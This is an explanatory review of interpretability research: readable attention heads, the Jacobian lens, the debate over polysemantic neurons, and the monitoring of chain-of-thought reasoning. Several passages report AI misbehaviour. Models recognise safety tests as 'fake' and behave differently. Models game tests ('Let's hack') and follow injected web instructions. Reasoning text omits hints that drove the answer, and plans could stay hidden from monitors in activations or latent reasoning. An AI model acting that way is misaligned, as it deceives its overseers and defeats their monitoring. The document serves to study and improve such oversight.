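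*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) makes a small change to the architecture instead. In an ordinary head, the numbers in a value vector can be any size and have no individual meaning. Oskin passes each number through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so it can act as a detector for some property of the token. Training also pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1 and, in some versions, towards being 0 most of the time. A more elaborate design combines pairs of detectors into "A and B" or "A and not B".

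This makes it easier to read what a head copies. Oskin leaves the queries and keys unchanged because Oskin considers the attention map readable already. But neither the map nor these detectors would explain why a head reads from "Sally".

Across five model designs with 125 million parameters each, 44% to 62% of the detectors varied with the text and were clearly on or off most of the time. These criteria don't measure whether a detector responds to a meaningful category. Oskin looked at the words that activated a sample of these detectors and found that about half of the sample had a clear theme, such as the economy or groups of people.

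Changing the heads appears to reduce capability only slightly, but the evidence is limited. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an ordinary model was right 25.4% of the time. When every head had simple detectors, the best version was right 23.1% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 146 rather than 109. Some of the other designs did slightly better than the ordinary model. Oskin trained each version only once, so small differences may be chance. One version, with nine of the twelve heads in each layer changed, failed to train.

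Oskin also combined the "A and B" heads with feed-forward layers built from similar logical operations. After one pass through the training data, these models were about as good as the ordinary one. After a second pass, the ordinary model was right 27.5% of the time, and the two readable models that Oskin kept training were right about 26% of the time. Combining the heads with these layers also reduced readability, as roughly two thirds of the detectors in the heads hardly responded to the text.

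One of the combined models completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The unit that contributed most promotes superlatives, and its rule has the form "A and not B", where both A and B detect determiners, words like "the" and "my". Oskin doesn't claim to understand why subtracting one determiner detector from another should produce superlatives. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the rule is still nonintuitive, though no longer inscrutable.

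## Labelling neurons and translating internal states into words

Tracing a circuit requires labels for its parts. Kamath and colleagues could explain why heads attended to "Sally" only because someone had already found that one feature stands for the names of aunts and uncles. Researchers can get these labels by translating the model's vectors into words from its vocabulary, or by collecting the texts that activate a single neuron and looking for what they share. Each approach had a prominent new result in 2026.

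### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A language model's final matrix, $W_U$, turns vectors into words by scoring the possible next tokens. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist tried applying this matrix to vectors from earlier layers, as though the model had stopped there. People call this method the logit lens because the scores are called logits. If "Paris" already had by far the highest score after layer 8 of 12, the last four layers would probably do little to change the prediction.

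The logit lens works reasonably well in late layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and by then the vector is close to its final state. It often produces gibberish in earlier layers, which may hold the same information in directions that later layers have yet to convert.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, takes this conversion into account. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the vector at one layer changes the final vectors, both at the same token position and at every later one. For very small changes the relationship is linear, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes it. They averaged these matrices over positions in 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix for each layer $\ell$:

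$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. To translate a vector $h$ from that layer, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\right)$$

and list the tokens with the highest scores. Replacing $J_\ell$ with a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged gives the logit lens again.

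Because the Jacobian lens averages over many prompts, it keeps directions that tend to make the model write a word across many texts, now or later. If a nudge in one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in some prompts and lowers it by 2 in as many others, the effects cancel and the lens doesn't connect that direction with "Paris". An older method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps before it. Powerful decoders have a different problem, since they can use a hidden state to derive facts that the model itself never worked out. The Jacobian lens partly avoids this because it is nearly linear and isn't trained to find a chosen property.

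Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked it to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the five numbers, but the lens also listed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In another, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" was the top word in several layers. When they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later layers, though the model wrote neither. The readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token of the copied sentence.

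Mint covered the counting experiment in *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*, a title that goes further than the evidence. Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space in the brain that many processes can use. They claim that some of a model's vectors have a similar function, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything. They also point out that the brain's workspace depends on loops of activity, which a transformer doesn't have within a single run.

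### Swapping and removing the words

A word in the readout might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer". They then swapped soccer for rugby inside the model. Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, $v$, and the swap measures how much of the vector lies along the two directions and exchanges the amounts. If the amounts were 4 for soccer and 1 for rugby, the new vector would be

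$$h' = h - 3\,v_{\text{soccer}} + 3\,v_{\text{rugby}}$$

with everything else unchanged. After the real swap, the model answered "Rugby". The researchers repeated this for 14 categories, choosing replacements that had not been among the model's ten likeliest answers, and the replacements reliably moved towards the top.

The researchers also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it noticed. When they had added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model processed the user's message, it named the word in most trials. It didn't write about lightning in its reply before naming it, so the vector wasn't simply making the model use the word at every opportunity.

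These results are less surprising than they look, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the model's whole vector for a concept by asking about it, then split that vector into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. They rescaled the parts to equal length and repeated the swaps with each. The lens part brought the replacement into the top five answers in 59% of trials, while the remainder did so in only 5%. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the relevant lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero. Some gap follows from defining the remainder by removing directions that promote words. But the remainder contained about 93% of the original vector's variance, so one might have expected it to have a larger effect.

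Removing words can change a model's behaviour as well as its reports. In tests for harmful conduct, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", as if the model had recognised the test, and removing the directions for those words could cause harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing them largely undid the improvement.

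### What the words leave out

There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so the token directions could together add up to almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the vectors that can be built this way the J-space, and admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. At every layer, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what passes from layer to layer has no translation of this kind. The lens may still capture more or less than a tenth of the computation, because variance doesn't measure how much each part of the activations matters.

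When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, parsed its input and made many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. The lens therefore reveals little about how the model builds a grammatical sentence, and is most useful for the kind of thinking that people would want to read, such as planning or deciding whether to deceive someone.

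A word's absence from the readout is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. In one comparison, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions. When it was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but no such label appeared anywhere, even though the model had used the property in both cases. An auditor who finds no trace of "trick" or "secretly" therefore can't conclude that the model isn't tricking anyone, though finding those words is a good reason to investigate. The lens showed both words in a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code.

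The basic lens is limited to concepts that fit in one token. With GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits 677 in two, it would have no direction for that number. Suppose the researcher who asked whether 677 is prime used the lens and found "prime", "divisible" and "yes" in the middle layers. She would know that the model had information about primes available before it answered. She still wouldn't know whether it had divided anything, because the list contains the results of a procedure and not the procedure itself. If "nine" and "seven" appear in order, as in the sum above, the order suggests a sequence of steps, but the parts of the model that turned one into the other remain unlabelled.

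### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons are an obvious place to look for those parts. A neuron's activation is one number, so a researcher can find the inputs that make it largest and ask what they have in common. Researchers call the neuron monosemantic if one property accounts for those inputs, and polysemantic if it takes several unrelated ones. A well-known polysemantic neuron in Inception v1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual reading, given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars share nothing that explains this, and the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

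The leading explanation was superposition. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one, but it could represent far more if each concept were a combination of neurons. The 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example that fits five concepts into two neurons. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", while 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". Concepts that occur together can be confused, though. If 0.5 and 0.5 meant "heart", the activations for "dog" and "heart" would add up to those for "apple". This matters less if most concepts are rare, because two of them seldom occur together.

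People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, which means that a neuron responds to several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, defines superposition as representing more features, approximately as directions, than the activations have dimensions. Some neurons must then be polysemantic, but a neuron could also be polysemantic for some other reason.

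In 2023 a project at OpenAI tried to automatically label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from texts marked with the neuron's activations. It then used the explanation alone to predict the activations, and a program compared the predictions with the real values. Explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. In the same year, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not think of any hypothesis.

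The argument for sparse autoencoders was that if concepts are spread over many neurons, researchers should look for features to label instead of labelling individual neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts how early excitement about this approach faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection to God. For practical tasks such as lie detection, features generally did no better than simpler methods.

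Sparse autoencoders also lose part of the signal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders at one layer of a language model made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers. The estimate is two years old and relies on extrapolation, but an unexplained remainder also limited Kamath and colleagues' tracing in Claude Haiku 3.5.

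### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its original evidence, much of which he had helped to produce. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he started OpenAI's labelling project. He now works for Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools and, according to Latent Space, recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire would benefit if customers believed that models are readable, but Cammarata is disowning conclusions that he had a professional reason to defend.

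He now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Almost any two objects share something, so this explanation could have been invented to fit the pictures, but it also fits other images. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron activates for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A label that covers cases like these is better than one that merely sounds reasonable, but it may still be incomplete. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

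The same 2020 paper contained a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and researchers took it as the original example of superposition. If it is one, a later part of the network should recover the car feature from those neurons. Cammarata says that nothing does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

He blames Inception v1's messy last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons, mainly on its architecture. With later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, he judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of room, which is called superposition, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mixed unrelated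 concepts. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This is the essay's best evidence against superposition, but it comes from an image model that is tiny by current standards.

Anthropic's earlier use of SoLU, a different nonlinear function, in language models is a precedent for worrying about architectural changes. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary, reports that the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%. It also reports that other features may have become harder to find, so a layer full of readable neurons could still contain features that those neurons do not show.

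Cammarata attributes most cases where a language model's neuron seems to respond to unrelated things to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the neuron comes to detect further, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, though the last phrase doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons turned out to respond to a single pattern when he looked more closely. One that responded to "pr" also responded to Bengali text and to strings of apparently random characters. The Bengali, when translated, contained words with "pr", and so did the strings when decoded.

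### What the percentages measure

Cammarata and his colleagues used current AI tools to audit neurons in several models. Their figures and the 1.7% from 2023 are based on different criteria, although headlines compared them.

| Neurons tested | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short explanation captures over half of the variance | 1.7% |
| Random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | about 70% |
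| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, about another 7% of neuron poles had two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

The two GPT-2 XL figures describe the same weights, so the network hasn't become clearer. Sampling error would account for only about four percentage points either way. The rest of the rise comes from better tools and a different test, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

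The choice of test alone can change the verdict on a neuron. Suppose that in 10,000 tokens of text, a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten tokens about the *Titanic*, 2 on 300 tokens about other voyages, and 0 on the rest. The explanation "the *Titanic*" predicts all the strongest activations but accounts for less than half of the variance, because there are so many weak ones. With that explanation, the neuron would fail the 2023 test, but someone who looked mainly at strong activations would say that its main function is to detect the *Titanic*.

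Cammarata's essay describes a real *Titanic* neuron of roughly this kind, whose weaker activations include stories about voyages and steam engines. He says that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how many weak activations are included, on the layer, and on what counts as "one thing". The tools also make mistakes. One classified the *Titanic* neuron as having unrelated functions because it used only earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. When he studied small samples more closely, counting strong activations, he put the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%.

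The Qwen figure also counts neuron poles rather than whole neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. If a neuron responds to French text with positive values and to cooking with negative ones, it has two meanings, but each of its poles has one. Counting poles therefore makes a high score easier to reach, though it may well be the sensible choice, because later layers can respond differently to the two signs.

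Even in older work, a looser test gave a much higher figure. People quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model used as the comparison for SoLU. The apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% is therefore a poor measure of progress, though this doesn't make Cammarata's figures wrong. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audits preliminary, and says he included a single number partly because early readers wanted one.

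### Replies to the essay

Some reactions were very enthusiastic, and one OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were mostly less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

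This is partly a disagreement about what a label is for. Cammarata cares most about why several things share a neuron. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" has an orderly history, which is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts. But that history doesn't help someone who sees the neuron activate on a new text and needs to know which meaning applies. As a practical compromise, *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups and explains each group separately. This avoids the question of whether the neuron has one complicated job or three simple ones.

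Other critics accepted less of the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Yudkowsky, who helped popularize the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", responded with a parable, and IBTimes UK counts him among the sharpest sceptics.

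Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true because they describe different things. A neuron can have a good label while nobody knows what the network uses it for. Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remained an open question. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, also allows that he could be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from that.

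Even if every neuron had one meaning, the vectors passed between layers could still represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. GPT-2 small, for example, has a separate embedding for each of 50,257 tokens in a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so many of these vectors have to overlap. Showing that each neuron has one meaning therefore wouldn't remove the need for tools such as the Jacobian lens.

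### Measuring how many neurons matter

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared in November 2026. In it, Curt Tigges and coauthors tested, among other things, how many neurons a model needs for each token. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the team kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

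So about 8% of those neurons account for most of their combined effect on a given token. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect one answer, but the figure leaves out the experts the model had not chosen and one expert that is always on, which the researchers left unchanged. Even 8% can be a lot of neurons to inspect, since 320 per layer in a model with 40 layers would be 12,800 for a single token. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders, that a small rise in loss can hide a large loss of ability, applies here too.

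inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and repeated the measurement on 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more. Whether larger models are cleaner depends on which number one prefers. For a person who has to read the explanation, the length of the list matters more than the fraction of the model that it covers. Neither number shows whether the neurons on the list mean anything.

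Independent evidence supports working with neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits. If this holds widely, researchers can trace a computation through the model's own parts and avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces. One could accept this result and still reject Cammarata's account of why neurons have the meanings they do.

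### From labelled parts to the whole model

Before this dispute, Chris Olah, who worked with Cammarata on the cat-and-car neuron and now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had asked in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread how researchers could get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's deliberately silly version of the problem, in which a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with one for socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly and still get no warning of the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, so checking every combination is infeasible.

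Cammarata expects each labelled neuron to limit the possible explanations of the neurons it connects to, making the rest easier to explain, just as each completed word in a crossword limits what the others can be. He suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than finding only the parts that contribute to, say, deception. The most ambitious version of his view, which he describes as highly speculative, is that such work may be most of what interpretability needs. Researchers could test the milder version by hiding some labels and trying to predict them from the weights and the labels of neighbouring neurons. If the predictions kept improving as more neurons were labelled, that would support the crossword comparison.

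Even a complete set of neuron labels would leave out the attention heads. The labels would also describe mainly what activates each neuron, but an explanation also has to cover how the neuron affects the rest of the model. Head Topics attributes a similar objection to Nanda, that full understanding has to include how neurons connect into circuits.

If the researcher had good labels for every neuron active when her model answered "Yes" about 677, she might find neurons for odd numbers, for questions about arithmetic and for a short answer coming next. A model could have all of these whether it tested for divisors or remembered a list of primes. A neuron for "not divisible by 7" would be stronger evidence that the model tested for divisors. She would then want to switch it off and ask again about 677, and about 679, which is 7 times 97.

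## Reasoning text and outside access in deployed systems

Developers train many current models, known as reasoning models, to write intermediate steps before an answer, sometimes thousands of tokens of them. This reasoning text, or chain of thought, is much easier to read than neuron activations. If the researcher asked such a model whether 677 is prime, it might write "7 × 96 = 672, remainder 5", work through the other primes up to 23, and then answer "Yes".

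### Text as working memory

The model takes each reasoning token back as input, so these tokens can be part of the computation as well as a commentary on it. Within one run of a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 5 can read what the first four layers have written at its own position or an earlier one, but no head can read a result that first appears in the output of layer 12, the last layer. To use that result again, the model has to write it out as a token and run again from the first layer.

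*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning text as working memory. It argues that a long enough chain of steps has to pass through this text, so people can read some of the model's work on a hard problem. The rest stays in the activations. One token from GPT-2's list of 50,257 carries less than 16 bits of information, while the vector that produced it has 768 numbers. Later attention heads can also read activations at earlier positions without that information appearing in the text.

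Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use tokens with meanings of its own, which people couldn't decode. They think current models mostly use language as people do, because those models learned from human writing first.

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning text by editing the text and letting the model continue. If changing "remainder 5" to "remainder 0" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", the answer depended on that line. If the answer stayed "Yes", the result would be less informative, because the model might have ignored the line or corrected it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this on Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the text's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

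Some reasoning text may come too late to affect the answer. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who looked for the final answer in models' activations and found that models often settled on it early, then kept writing.

### Explanations given afterwards

Text that a model writes after its answer can't have contributed to that answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for 36 + 59 and traced the features behind its answer, 95. One path through the model estimated the sum at about 92. Another found only the last digit, 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95.

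When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the tracing showed the model using a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. Nothing in that process makes its explanations match its calculations. The tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so it could have missed some carrying elsewhere in the model.

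Reasoning text can also mislead when it comes before the answer. In another test, the user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the researchers' tracing indicates that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. The answer may well have depended on the written 0.8, but the text presented the steps in the wrong order. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the tracing matched the written steps.

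Tracing takes hours of work per prompt. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, made a cruder comparison on a much larger scale, using more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models. For each multiple-choice question, a model gave an answer and then wrote five explanations of it. The researchers used attribution methods such as LIME and integrated gradients to score how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and to each explanation. They then measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed in ranking the words, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

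With LIME, the average was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model and the set of questions. With integrated gradients, it was between 0.39 and 0.46. Explanations of right answers matched no better overall than explanations of wrong ones. In one example, the words "sails" and "windy" contributed most to the answer "windy". The highest-scoring explanation, at 0.25, said that wind fills sails, and the lowest, at 0.08, drew mainly on "calm seas".

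These low numbers don't prove that the explanations were false. An explanation of several sentences draws on more of the prompt than a one-letter answer. The score also measures which words led the model to write the explanation, and these may differ from the reasons the explanation gives. Admoni and colleagues also trained the models to prefer explanations that matched well. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not to the other attribution method, so the models may have learned to score well more than to describe their reasons.

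### Planting a hint

An explanation is easier to check when the experimenter already knows something that influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. According to Young, it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer text is not a sign of a more complete explanation.

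Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A few of these switches may have had little to do with the hint, because any extra text might have changed the answer when two options were nearly tied.

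A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning text treated the hint as a reason for the answer. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to their size. The rate also depended on the hint. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. The judge may also have been more lenient, and the method of judging can change the score considerably. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 texts in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, the same search followed by a vote of three language models gave 82.6%, and using Claude Sonnet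 4 as the judge gave 69.7%.

The methods differ most when a text mentions a hint without openly relying on it. Suppose a model writes "The professor says B, but let me check", and then reaches B by a bad argument. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a strict judge may not, because the text presents the argument as the reason. For hints about the professor, the combined method gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. Young concludes that rates from studies that use different methods are not meaningfully comparable.

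Most users see only the answer, so Young also searched the reasoning text and the answer separately for words related to the hint. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the combined method | Hint words in the reasoning text but not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
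| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

In more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed a hint that appeared in the reasoning text. In another 11.8%, neither text contained any of the words. In 0.5%, the hint appeared only in the answer.

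The 55.4% figure may be too high, because the search counted ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a long text can easily contain for other reasons. Young also writes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement in their answers, but the numbers don't support a claim that strong, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning regardless of its content.

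### What reasoning text is good for

Korbak and colleagues, more than 40 researchers from rival companies and outside institutes, recommend investing in automatic monitors that read reasoning text, even if models often leave out what influenced them. Their case depends on distinguishing two reasons a model might write down its reasoning. The task may take more steps than the model can do without writing, or the model may only tend to write its reasoning down. Copying a professor's answer takes hardly any steps, so the experiments with hints mostly measure the tendency. A plan to sabotage a project without being noticed would probably need many steps, and some of them should appear in the text.

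Models that exploited flaws in a test or followed instructions hidden in a web page have often written plainly in their reasoning text that they were doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Monitors that read this text can catch more of this behavior than monitors that see only the model's actions. The text can be useful to a monitor even if it leaves out parts of the computation.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. A model could write down the harmless part of a plan and keep the rest in its activations. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and fewer tasks will require text as models become able to do more steps without writing. Reasoning text that reveals a harmful plan is therefore stronger evidence than text that reveals none.

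"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning as fragile. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward readable reasoning, so the text could drift away from normal English. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write acceptable text while doing the same thing as before. Even training on the final answers can affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

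OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking such changes by measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Another language model scores the text, which makes it practical to repeat the measurement for every new version. Both measures assess only the text, so reasoning with the made-up cosine of 0.8 could score well on each.

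### Reasoning in vectors

A design change could remove most of this reasoning text. In one kind of latent reasoning, the software feeds the model's last vector straight back in instead of picking a token at the end of a run. The model can then carry far more information from one step to the next, but it produces no readable text between those steps.

Looped transformers do something similar by passing the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before writing a token. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) notes that small looped models can solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and that researchers have begun to build larger ones for general language use.

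*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which each written token stands for $L$ consecutive steps. If $L$ is 8, a reader sees 100 of the 800 steps in a long calculation. With a large enough $L$, a model could do all nine divisions for 677 and write only "Yes". According to the paper, this may be hard to train because ordinary training corrects a model's predicted tokens and gives no direct guidance on the steps in between. Developers could also use the design to choose which steps appear as text, which would keep some of the reasoning readable.

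It isn't clear whether any leading system already works this way. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique of this type, and that this makes its internal traces harder to read. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention the technique, so the report needs confirmation.

People with the weights could still record every vector in a looped model, but they would need tools such as the Jacobian lens to translate them into words.

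### What outsiders can see

How much of this anyone can check depends on how they reach the model.

| Access | What an outsider can record | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The answer, and sometimes the reasoning text or a summary of it | The prompt |
| Interface that returns token probabilities | Also the probabilities of some possible tokens | The prompt |
| Open weights | Every token, attention weight and activation | Also the reasoning text, activations and weights |
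| Open weights and training data | Also the text the model learned from | Also the training data, by training a new model |

A chat window allows simple experiments on the prompt, but they take many repetitions. Suppose the real probability of "Yes" is 0.90 for one wording of the question about 677 and 0.92 for another. The researcher would need more than 1,600 runs of each wording to detect that difference reliably by counting answers. An interface that returns token probabilities would give her both numbers after one run of each. It would also be enough for some attribution methods. Admoni and colleagues computed their LIME scores using only the probabilities of the output tokens, from 500 altered versions of each prompt.

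The company can also change a hosted model or add hidden instructions to the prompt, so the researcher may not be able to repeat her experiment a month later. If she has downloaded the weights, she can run the same model whenever she likes.

Closed weights also make published results harder to check. Anthropic's researchers can trace features in Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, but nobody outside the company can repeat the work on that model without permission. Without it, outsiders can only try the same methods on open models and look for similar mechanisms.

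Developers also decide how much reasoning text to release. OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of the full text since it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In 2025, Google began to summarise Gemini's reasoning, and Anthropic began to summarise Claude's reasoning when it was long. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full. Anyone who runs an open-weight model receives every token it writes, so the developer can't withhold the reasoning text. A summary adds a further step between the user and the computation, and the language model that usually writes it can leave out important parts of the reasoning.

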